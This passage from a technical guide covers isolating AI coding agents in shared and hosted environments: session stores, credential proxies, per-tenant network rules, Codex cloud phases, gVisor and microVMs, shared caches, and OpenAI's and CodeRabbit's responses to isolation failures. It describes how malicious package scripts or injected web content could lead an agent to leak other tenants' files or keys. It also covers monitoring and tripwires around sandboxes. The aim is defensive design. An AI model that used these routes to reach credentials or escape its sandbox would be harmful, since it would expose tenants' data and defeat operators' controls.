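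Separate system accounts would enforce the boundary between tenants, as they would with the Copilot SDK. Claude Code's shell sandbox can also enforce it if the developer restricts what commands may read. The `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting is convenient because one managed rule adapts to each session's working directory. Anthropic says it covers home directories and mounted volumes, so a developer who keeps tenants' files in `/srv` should test whether it blocks reads there.

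A container around the whole subprocess also confines the hooks, tool servers and file tools that the shell sandbox leaves out, provided it includes only one tenant's files. Anthropic's pages differ on whether this is necessary. The hosting guide explains how to separate tenants inside a shared container, while the features guide tells developers to run each tenant in its own filesystem. The features guide's stricter advice is right for an agent with a shell.

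Even an agent without a shell can leak files. In *Hosting your agent*, a worked example from Anthropic, Tang and Sharma (2026) put a web research agent on a server. The laptop version could search the web and read files. Tang and Sharma left file reading out of the server version's tool list because users couldn't upload anything, so the only files worth reading were other sessions' transcripts and the container's environment. A malicious web page might have led the agent to reveal them.

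The sample output suggests that developers should check whether a shorter tool list really restricts the agent, because the message that starts each session still lists the file-reading tool and the shell as available. The shorter list probably determines which tools run without approval, not which tools the agent has.

### Saved sessions can collide

Local transcripts disappear with the container, so a service that runs on several machines usually copies them to shared storage. The SDK does this through a `SessionStore`, which the developer connects to a database or file-storage service. Anthropic's *Persist sessions to external storage* explains that the store identifies each transcript by a session ID and a project key that encodes the working directory.

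A shared project key can expose one tenant's sessions to another, even when they have separate containers. If the shop gives Ana and Ben their own containers but mounts each person's files at `/workspace`, their sessions will have the same project key. Ana's application could then load Ben's payroll conversation when it uses the SDK's `continue` option, which loads the newest session in the store.

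A separate storage prefix for each tenant prevents this. The application can also look up a session's identifier and owner in its own database, then resume that session instead of using `continue`.

The store's password also needs protecting. The SDK's library copies the transcripts to the store, and in a typical container it runs beside the agent under the same account, so a shell command may be able to find the password. If that password opens the whole store, Ana's script could read everyone's conversations without leaving her container's filesystem. Giving each tenant a password that opens only their part of the store would limit the damage.

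### Keys stay outside the container

The agent also needs a key to call the model. By default, the subprocess reads the key from the `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` environment variable, which the commands it runs can usually read too.

Other secrets can reach the agent the same way. In TypeScript, the SDK's `env` option replaces the subprocess's whole environment, so Anthropic's example first copies in all the application's variables to preserve essentials such as the search path. If the web application keeps its database password in a variable, the agent gets it. The Python SDK always passes on the application's variables. A TypeScript developer can copy only the variables the agent needs, while a Python developer has to start the application with as few secrets in its environment variables as possible.

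Anthropic recommends keeping keys out of the agent's environment altogether. A gateway in front of the container checks who the user is, and a proxy outside the container adds keys to approved requests. This is the server version of the credential masking that Claude Code offers on a laptop. If Ana asks her agent to fetch code from the company's git server:

1. The gateway checks Ana's login, confirms that the session belongs to her and forwards her message to her container.
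2. The agent sends a request for the code without a credential.
3. The proxy checks that Ana's container may contact the git server.
4. The proxy adds her git token, records the request and sends it on.

Tang and Sharma built the gateway part for Kubernetes. In their demonstration, when a user called Bob tries to send a message to another user Alice's session, the gateway rejects it with a 403 error. The agent's server has no login check in this design, so the network must block all access to it except through the gateway.

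The proxy can add a key only to a request it can read. For calls to the model this is easy, because the developer can set `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` so that the agent sends them to the proxy unencrypted. Requests to most other services are encrypted before they reach the proxy. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes two solutions:

- **A custom tool.** The agent asks a git tool for the code, and a service outside the container makes the authenticated request. Nothing has to decrypt traffic, but the developer needs a tool for each service.
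- **A proxy that decrypts traffic.** This works with any web service, but every container has to trust the proxy's certificate.

Node.js's built-in `fetch()`, which the shop's tests may well use, ignores the environment variables that direct traffic to a proxy by default. Anthropic's example of a hardened container has no network and reaches the proxy through a Unix socket, so `fetch()` fails there instead of bypassing the proxy. In Node.js 24 and later, the developer can make `fetch()` use the proxy variables by setting `NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY=1`.

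These measures offer little protection if the project's files also contain the keys. Anthropic warns that even a read-only copy of the code can expose passwords in `.env` files, registry tokens in `.npmrc` and private keys. It suggests copying in only the source files the agent needs.

### Outbound rules for each tenant

Ana's agent needs access to the package registry and the git server, while Ben's needs the accounting service. If the proxy applied one combined list of allowed domains to both agents, a script in Ana's package could send data to the accounting service, perhaps with Ben's credential attached. Anthropic therefore advises developers to give tenants separate outbound addresses, credentials or domain lists.

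To apply these rules, the proxy must reliably identify which tenant sent each request. This is difficult in a shared container because Ana's script can use the proxy address meant for Ben. If each tenant has a separate container with its own socket to the proxy, the socket identifies the tenant.

The list also has to suit the agent's work. Tang and Sharma's Kubernetes version lets the agent's container reach only Anthropic's API, which is enough for their research agent but would stop Ana's agent from installing packages. Even with access this limited, the proxy should reject requests that already carry an API key, to avoid the flaw in Cowork's filter.

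### What survives between sessions

The lifetime of a container determines how much a session can leave behind for the next one. Anthropic describes three main patterns.

| | Short-lived | Long-running | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container runs | For one task | Continuously, often with several sessions | While the user is active |
| Conversation | Lost at the end | On local disk until the container restarts | Saved in a `SessionStore` |
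| Project and memory files | Lost unless the application copies them out | On local disk until the container restarts | Lost unless the developer stores them separately |
| Typical use | Fixing a bug, extracting data from invoices | Email agent, busy chat bot | Research or support that continues over days |

The short-lived pattern is safest for tenants because destroying the container also destroys any hook, program or hidden instruction an attacker saved in it. But anything the application keeps, such as Ana's edited code, can still carry a malicious change into the next container.

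If a long-running container serves several tenants, their files and transcripts accumulate in one place until a restart, which deletes everything the developer hasn't stored elsewhere. The developer therefore can't rely on the container to clear data or to keep it.

Under the hybrid pattern, a conversation can be restored without the files it concerns, because a `SessionStore` saves only transcripts. If Ana's container shuts down while she is at lunch, the agent may resume with a transcript of changes to `cart.js` that are no longer on disk. The developer can avoid this by mounting a volume that holds only Ana's project.

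Parts of a transcript can also be lost. The SDK tries up to three times to send each part to the store. If it fails, it drops that part, reports a `mirror_error` and lets the agent continue. In a new session, the local copy remains for as long as the container does. If the session was resumed from the store, the SDK deletes the local copy when the session ends, so any dropped part is permanently lost. The SDK never deletes from the store on its own, so the application has to remove old conversations, as with the Copilot SDK.

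### How many sessions fit on a server

Each session has its own subprocess, so memory usually limits how many can run at once. Anthropic gives this formula:

```text
sessions per host = (host memory - overhead) / memory ceiling per session
```

Suppose the shop rents a server with 64 GiB of memory. The operating system and the web application use 4 GiB, and the largest sessions reach 2 GiB. The server can hold (64 − 4) / 2 = 30 sessions at once. Of these example numbers, the maximum memory per session is the one that needs measuring.

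Anthropic suggests starting with 1 GiB of memory, 5 GiB of disk space and one processor for each agent, but memory use grows as a session continues. With a ceiling of 1 GiB, the formula would give 60 sessions, but if they all grew to 2 GiB, the server would need 124 GiB. Anthropic recommends finding the real ceiling by running a typical session to its full length and recording its peak memory. For a coding agent, that measurement should include the processes the agent starts, because a test suite may use more memory than the agent does.

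The formula also leaves out processors. Thirty agents would need 30 processors at Anthropic's starting figure of one each, though many sessions spend most of their time waiting for the model or the user.

A session has no overall time limit, so one that gets stuck can hold its memory indefinitely. The `maxTurns` option limits how many rounds of tool calls the agent makes. Container limits also help, and Anthropic's hardened example allows 2 GB of memory, two processors and 100 processes. If each tenant has a separate container, a runaway test suite in Ana's session exhausts only her allowance, but in a shared container it could stop Ben's session as well as hers.

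### What a container per tenant costs

Anthropic estimates that a container with minimal resources costs about $0.05 an hour, while a single long session can use several dollars' worth of model tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. In Tang and Sharma's example, the first research question took 21 seconds and cost about $0.05 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same as an hour of container time.

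By this comparison, saving money on containers is a weak reason to put several tenants in one. But the comparison assumes that the agent is working, and an idle container still costs money even though it uses no tokens. At $0.05 an hour, a container that runs all month costs about $36, so a service with 1,000 mostly inactive customers would pay about $36,000 a month to keep one ready for each. If each container ran for only 20 hours a month, the total would be $1,000.

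Shutting down idle containers makes users wait when they return. Tang and Sharma reduce the delay by keeping a few containers started but unassigned. Their design also needs a gateway, a database that records which container holds each session, and someone to run the cluster. Anthropic's hourly figure includes none of these, and together they may cost a small company more than the containers do.

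Containers on one server still share its kernel. According to Anthropic, gVisor's extra protection is often worth the overhead for services that have many tenants or process untrusted content. Pure computation runs at almost full speed under gVisor, but work that constantly opens and closes files can run 10 to 200 times slower. A JavaScript test suite may open thousands of small files, so Ana would probably notice the slowdown. A Firecracker microVM can start in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory, not counting what the guest system uses. It may be the better choice for her tests if the shop's hosting provider supports it.

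## Hosted coding services: one environment per task, and what the environments share

Building and securing a server for agents is a lot of work for a small shop. Ana could instead use a service that runs the coding agent on the provider's machines, such as Codex cloud or Claude Code on the web. These services create a separate environment for each task or session, with a copy of the project and common development tools. The script in Ana's package can't reach her SSH keys or her other projects, because they aren't on the provider's machine. It can still reach the shop's code and any credentials she has supplied.

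### What the provider has to protect

A sandbox on Ana's laptop protects the laptop from the agent. The provider of a hosted service has to protect its own systems from the code it runs, and to protect tenants from each other. Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, also runs code and faces this threat, which Anthropic describes as more traditional than the one Claude Code faces.

The code may also be malicious from the start. Developers rarely try to attack their own laptops, but a hosted service runs code for anyone who can open an account, including attackers. Training the model to resist injected instructions does little to stop a customer who asks for a harmful command directly.

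Before launching code execution on claude.ai, Anthropic spent most of its security effort on network configuration, authentication between internal services, and the software that starts and manages containers. These parts were newer and less tested than gVisor and seccomp.

### Codex cloud: set-up first, then the agent

Codex on a personal computer limits each command to the workspace. Codex cloud puts the whole task in a container and divides it into two phases. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes the steps as they stood in spring 2026:

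1. Codex creates a container and copies in the shop's code from the branch Ana chose.
2. In the set-up phase, it installs the project's packages and runs any set-up script Ana has written. This phase has internet access and can use secrets she has configured, such as a token for a private package registry.
3. Codex removes the secrets and applies the environment's network setting, which is off by default.
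4. In the agent phase, the model edits files and runs commands, including the tests.
5. Codex shows Ana its answer and the lines it changed. She can then open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the changes into the shop's main code.

If the script in Ana's package starts during the tests, it finds no registry token in its environment and has no connection to send anything over.

However, some packages run a script during installation. The script runs in the set-up phase, when both the token and the network are available, so separating the phases doesn't protect against it. Ana can limit the damage by using a token that can only download packages.

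Ana also has to make sure that the token doesn't outlast the set-up phase. Codex removes secrets from the environment variables, but files that the set-up script writes stay in the container. OpenAI suggests adding variables to the shell's startup file if they need to persist, which is fine for ordinary settings but would make a token available to the agent. The token would also last for the whole task if she configured it as an ordinary variable instead of a secret.

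Some projects also need the network during the agent phase, for instance because their tests download sample data. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes two ways to limit this access. Ana can list the allowed domains, and she can allow only request types that normally retrieve information, which blocks ordinary uploads. A request for a page can still carry some data in its address, so a short list of domains is the more important protection.

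OpenAI's network defaults differ between products. OpenAI also offers hosted sandboxes to developers who build their own agents, and it documented in October that these allow all outbound connections by default. A developer who expects them to behave like Codex cloud would leave the network open by mistake. Developers can turn off network access or limit it to a list of up to 100 exact hosts, and can save this policy in a template that later sessions can't loosen.

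In the same month, OpenAI released a new Codex Cloud that runs tasks in virtual machines and can connect them to a company's private network, which hosted environments normally cannot reach. Tailscale, whose software makes that connection, warned on October 6 that by default Codex could reach nearly everything on such a network. It advises customers to tag the key that Codex uses, so that each task's machine follows rules written for Codex instead of getting the access of whoever created the key. If Ana wants the agent to use only a test service, the rules can allow only that service.

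### claude.ai: a second kernel in front of the host's

claude.ai runs each session's code in a gVisor container, which puts a second kernel between the program and the host's. Suppose Ben uploads his invoices to claude.ai, and Claude writes a Python program to add them up. When the program opens an invoice:

1. It makes the same system call as it would on any Linux machine.
2. gVisor intercepts the call before the host's kernel carries it out, and passes it to gVisor's own kernel.
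3. gVisor's kernel checks its own records of the container's files and processes and works out the result.
4. If it needs something from the host, such as more memory, it makes a request of its own. A filter limits it to a restricted set of system calls.

A malicious program would therefore need a flaw in gVisor's kernel, and usually a second flaw to reach the rest of the host.

The container runs on isolated infrastructure with no access to Ben's computer, and its filesystem lasts for one session. Anthropic considers the potential damage minimal for these reasons. But Claude has no persistent workspace, so this arrangement suits a calculation on a few uploaded files better than weeks of work on the shop's code.

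### AWS: a separate kernel for each session

AgentCore Runtime, a service for running agents from Amazon's cloud division AWS, gives each session its own microVM, and so its own kernel.

| | Ordinary container | gVisor container | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What handles the program's system calls | The host's kernel | gVisor's kernel, a program on the host | A Linux kernel inside the microVM |
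| What a hostile program must get past | The host's kernel | gVisor's kernel, then the host's limits on gVisor | The hypervisor, usually after taking over the guest's kernel |
| Compatibility with Linux programs | Full, in most cases | Good, but gVisor imitates Linux and can behave differently | Full, in most cases |

InfoQ (2026) reports that a related AWS product, Lambda MicroVMs, shares no kernel or resources between sessions. The claim about resources is probably too strong, since one physical computer normally runs many microVMs. But Firecracker, the software behind the product, also handles more than 15 trillion function calls a month for AWS customers, so attackers have had good reason to try to escape it.

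Other companies now sell hosted microVMs. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) describes a Docker service that lets developers move work between a laptop and Docker's servers using the same command-line tool.

According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, a microVM starts with the first request in a session. By default, AWS shuts it down after 15 minutes without activity or after eight hours in total, and clears its memory. A later request in the same session starts a new one. Files disappear with the old microVM unless the customer has set up persistent storage.

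The microVM separates one session from another, but AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* leaves several other tasks to the customer:

- **Limiting the session's own access.** The customer assigns the agent a role, which is a set of permissions for AWS services. Any code in the microVM can get that role's credentials, including the script in Ana's package. AWS warns that the permissions its command-line tool creates are too broad for production.
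- **Checking who owns a session.** AWS leaves it to the shop's application to track which user each session belongs to, as the Copilot SDK does.
- **Keeping users in separate sessions.** On persistent storage, the system records file permissions but doesn't enforce them within a session. If the shop put Ana and Ben in one session, separate system accounts wouldn't keep their files apart.

A customer can also separate the agent from the code it writes. AWS recommends Lambda MicroVMs for this, because code that runs alongside the agent can read the agent's credentials and memory. With a separate microVM for each task, Ana's test suite would run on a machine that holds neither. This is the cloud equivalent of the split between agent and sandbox in Willison's prototypes.

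### Keeping the GitHub token outside

Hosted coding agents usually need to download a project and upload their changes, so they need some access to GitHub. Codex cloud removes secrets after set-up, which works badly for a credential that the agent needs until the end of the task. Claude Code on the web instead gives each session a new virtual machine and keeps the user's GitHub token outside it, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*.

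Git inside the virtual machine uses a substitute credential with narrower rights. A proxy replaces it with Ana's real token, much as in Claude Code's credential masking. The proxy also accepts uploads only to the session's current working branch and passes on GitHub API requests only for repositories attached to the session.

An ordinary list of allowed domains can't set limits this narrow. In the cloud session, the script in her package can't use her token to change the shop's main branch or another client's repository. It could still add a harmful change to the working branch, so she has to review that branch before merging it.

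Other credentials have less protection. As of July 2026, Claude Code on the web had no secrets store. Anyone who uses an environment and any command in the session can read the environment's variables, so Anthropic tells users not to put passwords or keys in them. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes have a vault that keeps the real values outside the sandbox.

The default network setting is also more open than Codex cloud's. It allows a long list of package registries, code-hosting sites and cloud platforms, so Ana's agent can install packages without extra configuration. But anyone can open an account on many of those platforms, so the list limits where code comes from better than it limits where data goes. Even with network access turned off, the GitHub proxy and the connection to Anthropic's API still work. Connectors to other services also work, because their traffic passes through Anthropic's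 servers, so users should remove any that a task doesn't need.

### What separate environments still share

Each task may have its own kernel and filesystem and still depend on services that many tasks use.

| Shared part | Why tasks share it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror, a local copy of a public registry | Tasks can install packages without contacting the public internet | An altered package reaches every task that installs it |
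| Cache or snapshot | New tasks can skip set-up | Files left by one set-up appear in later tasks |
| Credential | One login is easier to manage than thousands | Each task gets the combined access, and logs may not show which task used it |
| Control service, which starts environments and directs requests to them | Every task needs one | A mistake can connect a user to the wrong environment or start code outside its sandbox |
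| Storage | Files have to outlast the environment | One task can read or change another's files |

Tasks commonly share caches. Codex cloud, as OpenAI described it in spring, saves the container's state after set-up for up to 12 hours. On Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to the environment shares it. If a malicious package altered a development tool during set-up, Ana's colleagues would start their tasks with the altered tool until the cache expired or someone reset it. A token that the set-up script wrote to a file could spread the same way.

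Claude Code on the web reuses a snapshot of the filesystem for about seven days, and administrators can share an environment's configuration with the whole organisation. Both services rebuild the saved state when someone changes the set-up script, but the discovery that a package is malicious would not trigger a rebuild. After such a discovery, the shop should force a rebuild and replace any credentials that the set-up used.

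AWS customers can share files between microVMs. According to AWS News Feed (2026), sessions on AgentCore can use common storage for downloaded packages and skills, which are reusable instructions for the agent. InfoQ (2026) describes a newer AWS option in which several agents work in one directory that holds code, tests and documentation. A shared directory makes sense for agents that divide one task for Ana. It would be a poor arrangement for Ana and Ben, because a separate kernel can't protect files that both their sessions are allowed to change.

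A shared cache is much safer if tasks can only read it and a separate, trusted process writes to it. Narrow credentials for each task also help, because they limit what a stolen credential can do and make the logs more informative.

All the sharing that these three companies document is within one customer's organisation, so it mainly exposes colleagues to one another. For one customer's task to affect another customer, there would usually have to be a failure in the isolation or in a service that the provider runs for all its customers.

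### OpenAI's redesign after a shared service failed

In July 2026, isolation between research runs at OpenAI failed through a shared package service and a shared credential. This happened in an internal research environment, not in Codex cloud or another customer product.

OpenAI's redesign assumes that any single workload, service or machine may be compromised, including through a vulnerability nobody knew about. For high-risk or untrusted code, it has three main parts:

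1. **Virtual-machine sandboxes.** The code has to run in a virtual machine that restricts its access to the host and the surrounding systems.
2. **Two independent network layers.** One set of rules applies at the sandbox, and a separate set applies across the cluster, the group of machines that runs the sandboxes. If hostile code disabled the first set, the second would still restrict its connections.
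3. **Hardened supporting services.** OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach, so that none of them offers a way around the boundary.

The third part is necessary because the first two can't replace it. If a task needs a package service, both network layers have to allow the connection. The virtual machine doesn't limit what the service does with a request, so the service needs its own limits.

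OpenAI also prohibits high-risk workloads from reaching the internet indirectly through another system. It lets some of them use a service that provides cached internet content, but only for specific purposes. Other controls are meant to prevent a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

As part of the plan, OpenAI is also adding monitoring to the machines that host the sandboxes and planting tripwires that raise an alarm when touched. It is using its own models to look for weaknesses in the research environment and building a tool that can quickly stop evaluations across the company. Several of these changes were unfinished when OpenAI published the plan, which includes no test results. The plan is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI thinks went wrong than of how well the new design works.

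*Sandbox security* gives similar advice to developers who supply their own machines for OpenAI's agents. It recommends virtual machines or similar isolation, separate environments for users who must not share data, and a broker outside the environment that adds credentials to approved requests. The environment still needs one key to connect to OpenAI. Code in the environment can read that key, so OpenAI gives the key no other rights.

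### CodeRabbit: one tool outside the sandbox

A provider can also have a sound sandbox but fail to run every tool inside it. CodeRabbit, which reviews code for many customers, runs several checking tools on their projects. In January 2025, researchers at Kudelski Security told the company that one of these tools, RuboCop, was running outside the sandbox on a shared service.

According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company turned RuboCop off within an hour, replaced the relevant credentials within three hours and moved the tool into the sandbox within twelve. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data, and an audit found no other service outside the sandbox.

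Replacing the credentials was important because moving the tool would not have stopped someone from using a key they had already copied. The most useful long-term change was an automatic check that prevents CodeRabbit from deploying a service outside the sandbox, because the company made the original mistake when deploying one tool and could repeat it with each tool it adds.
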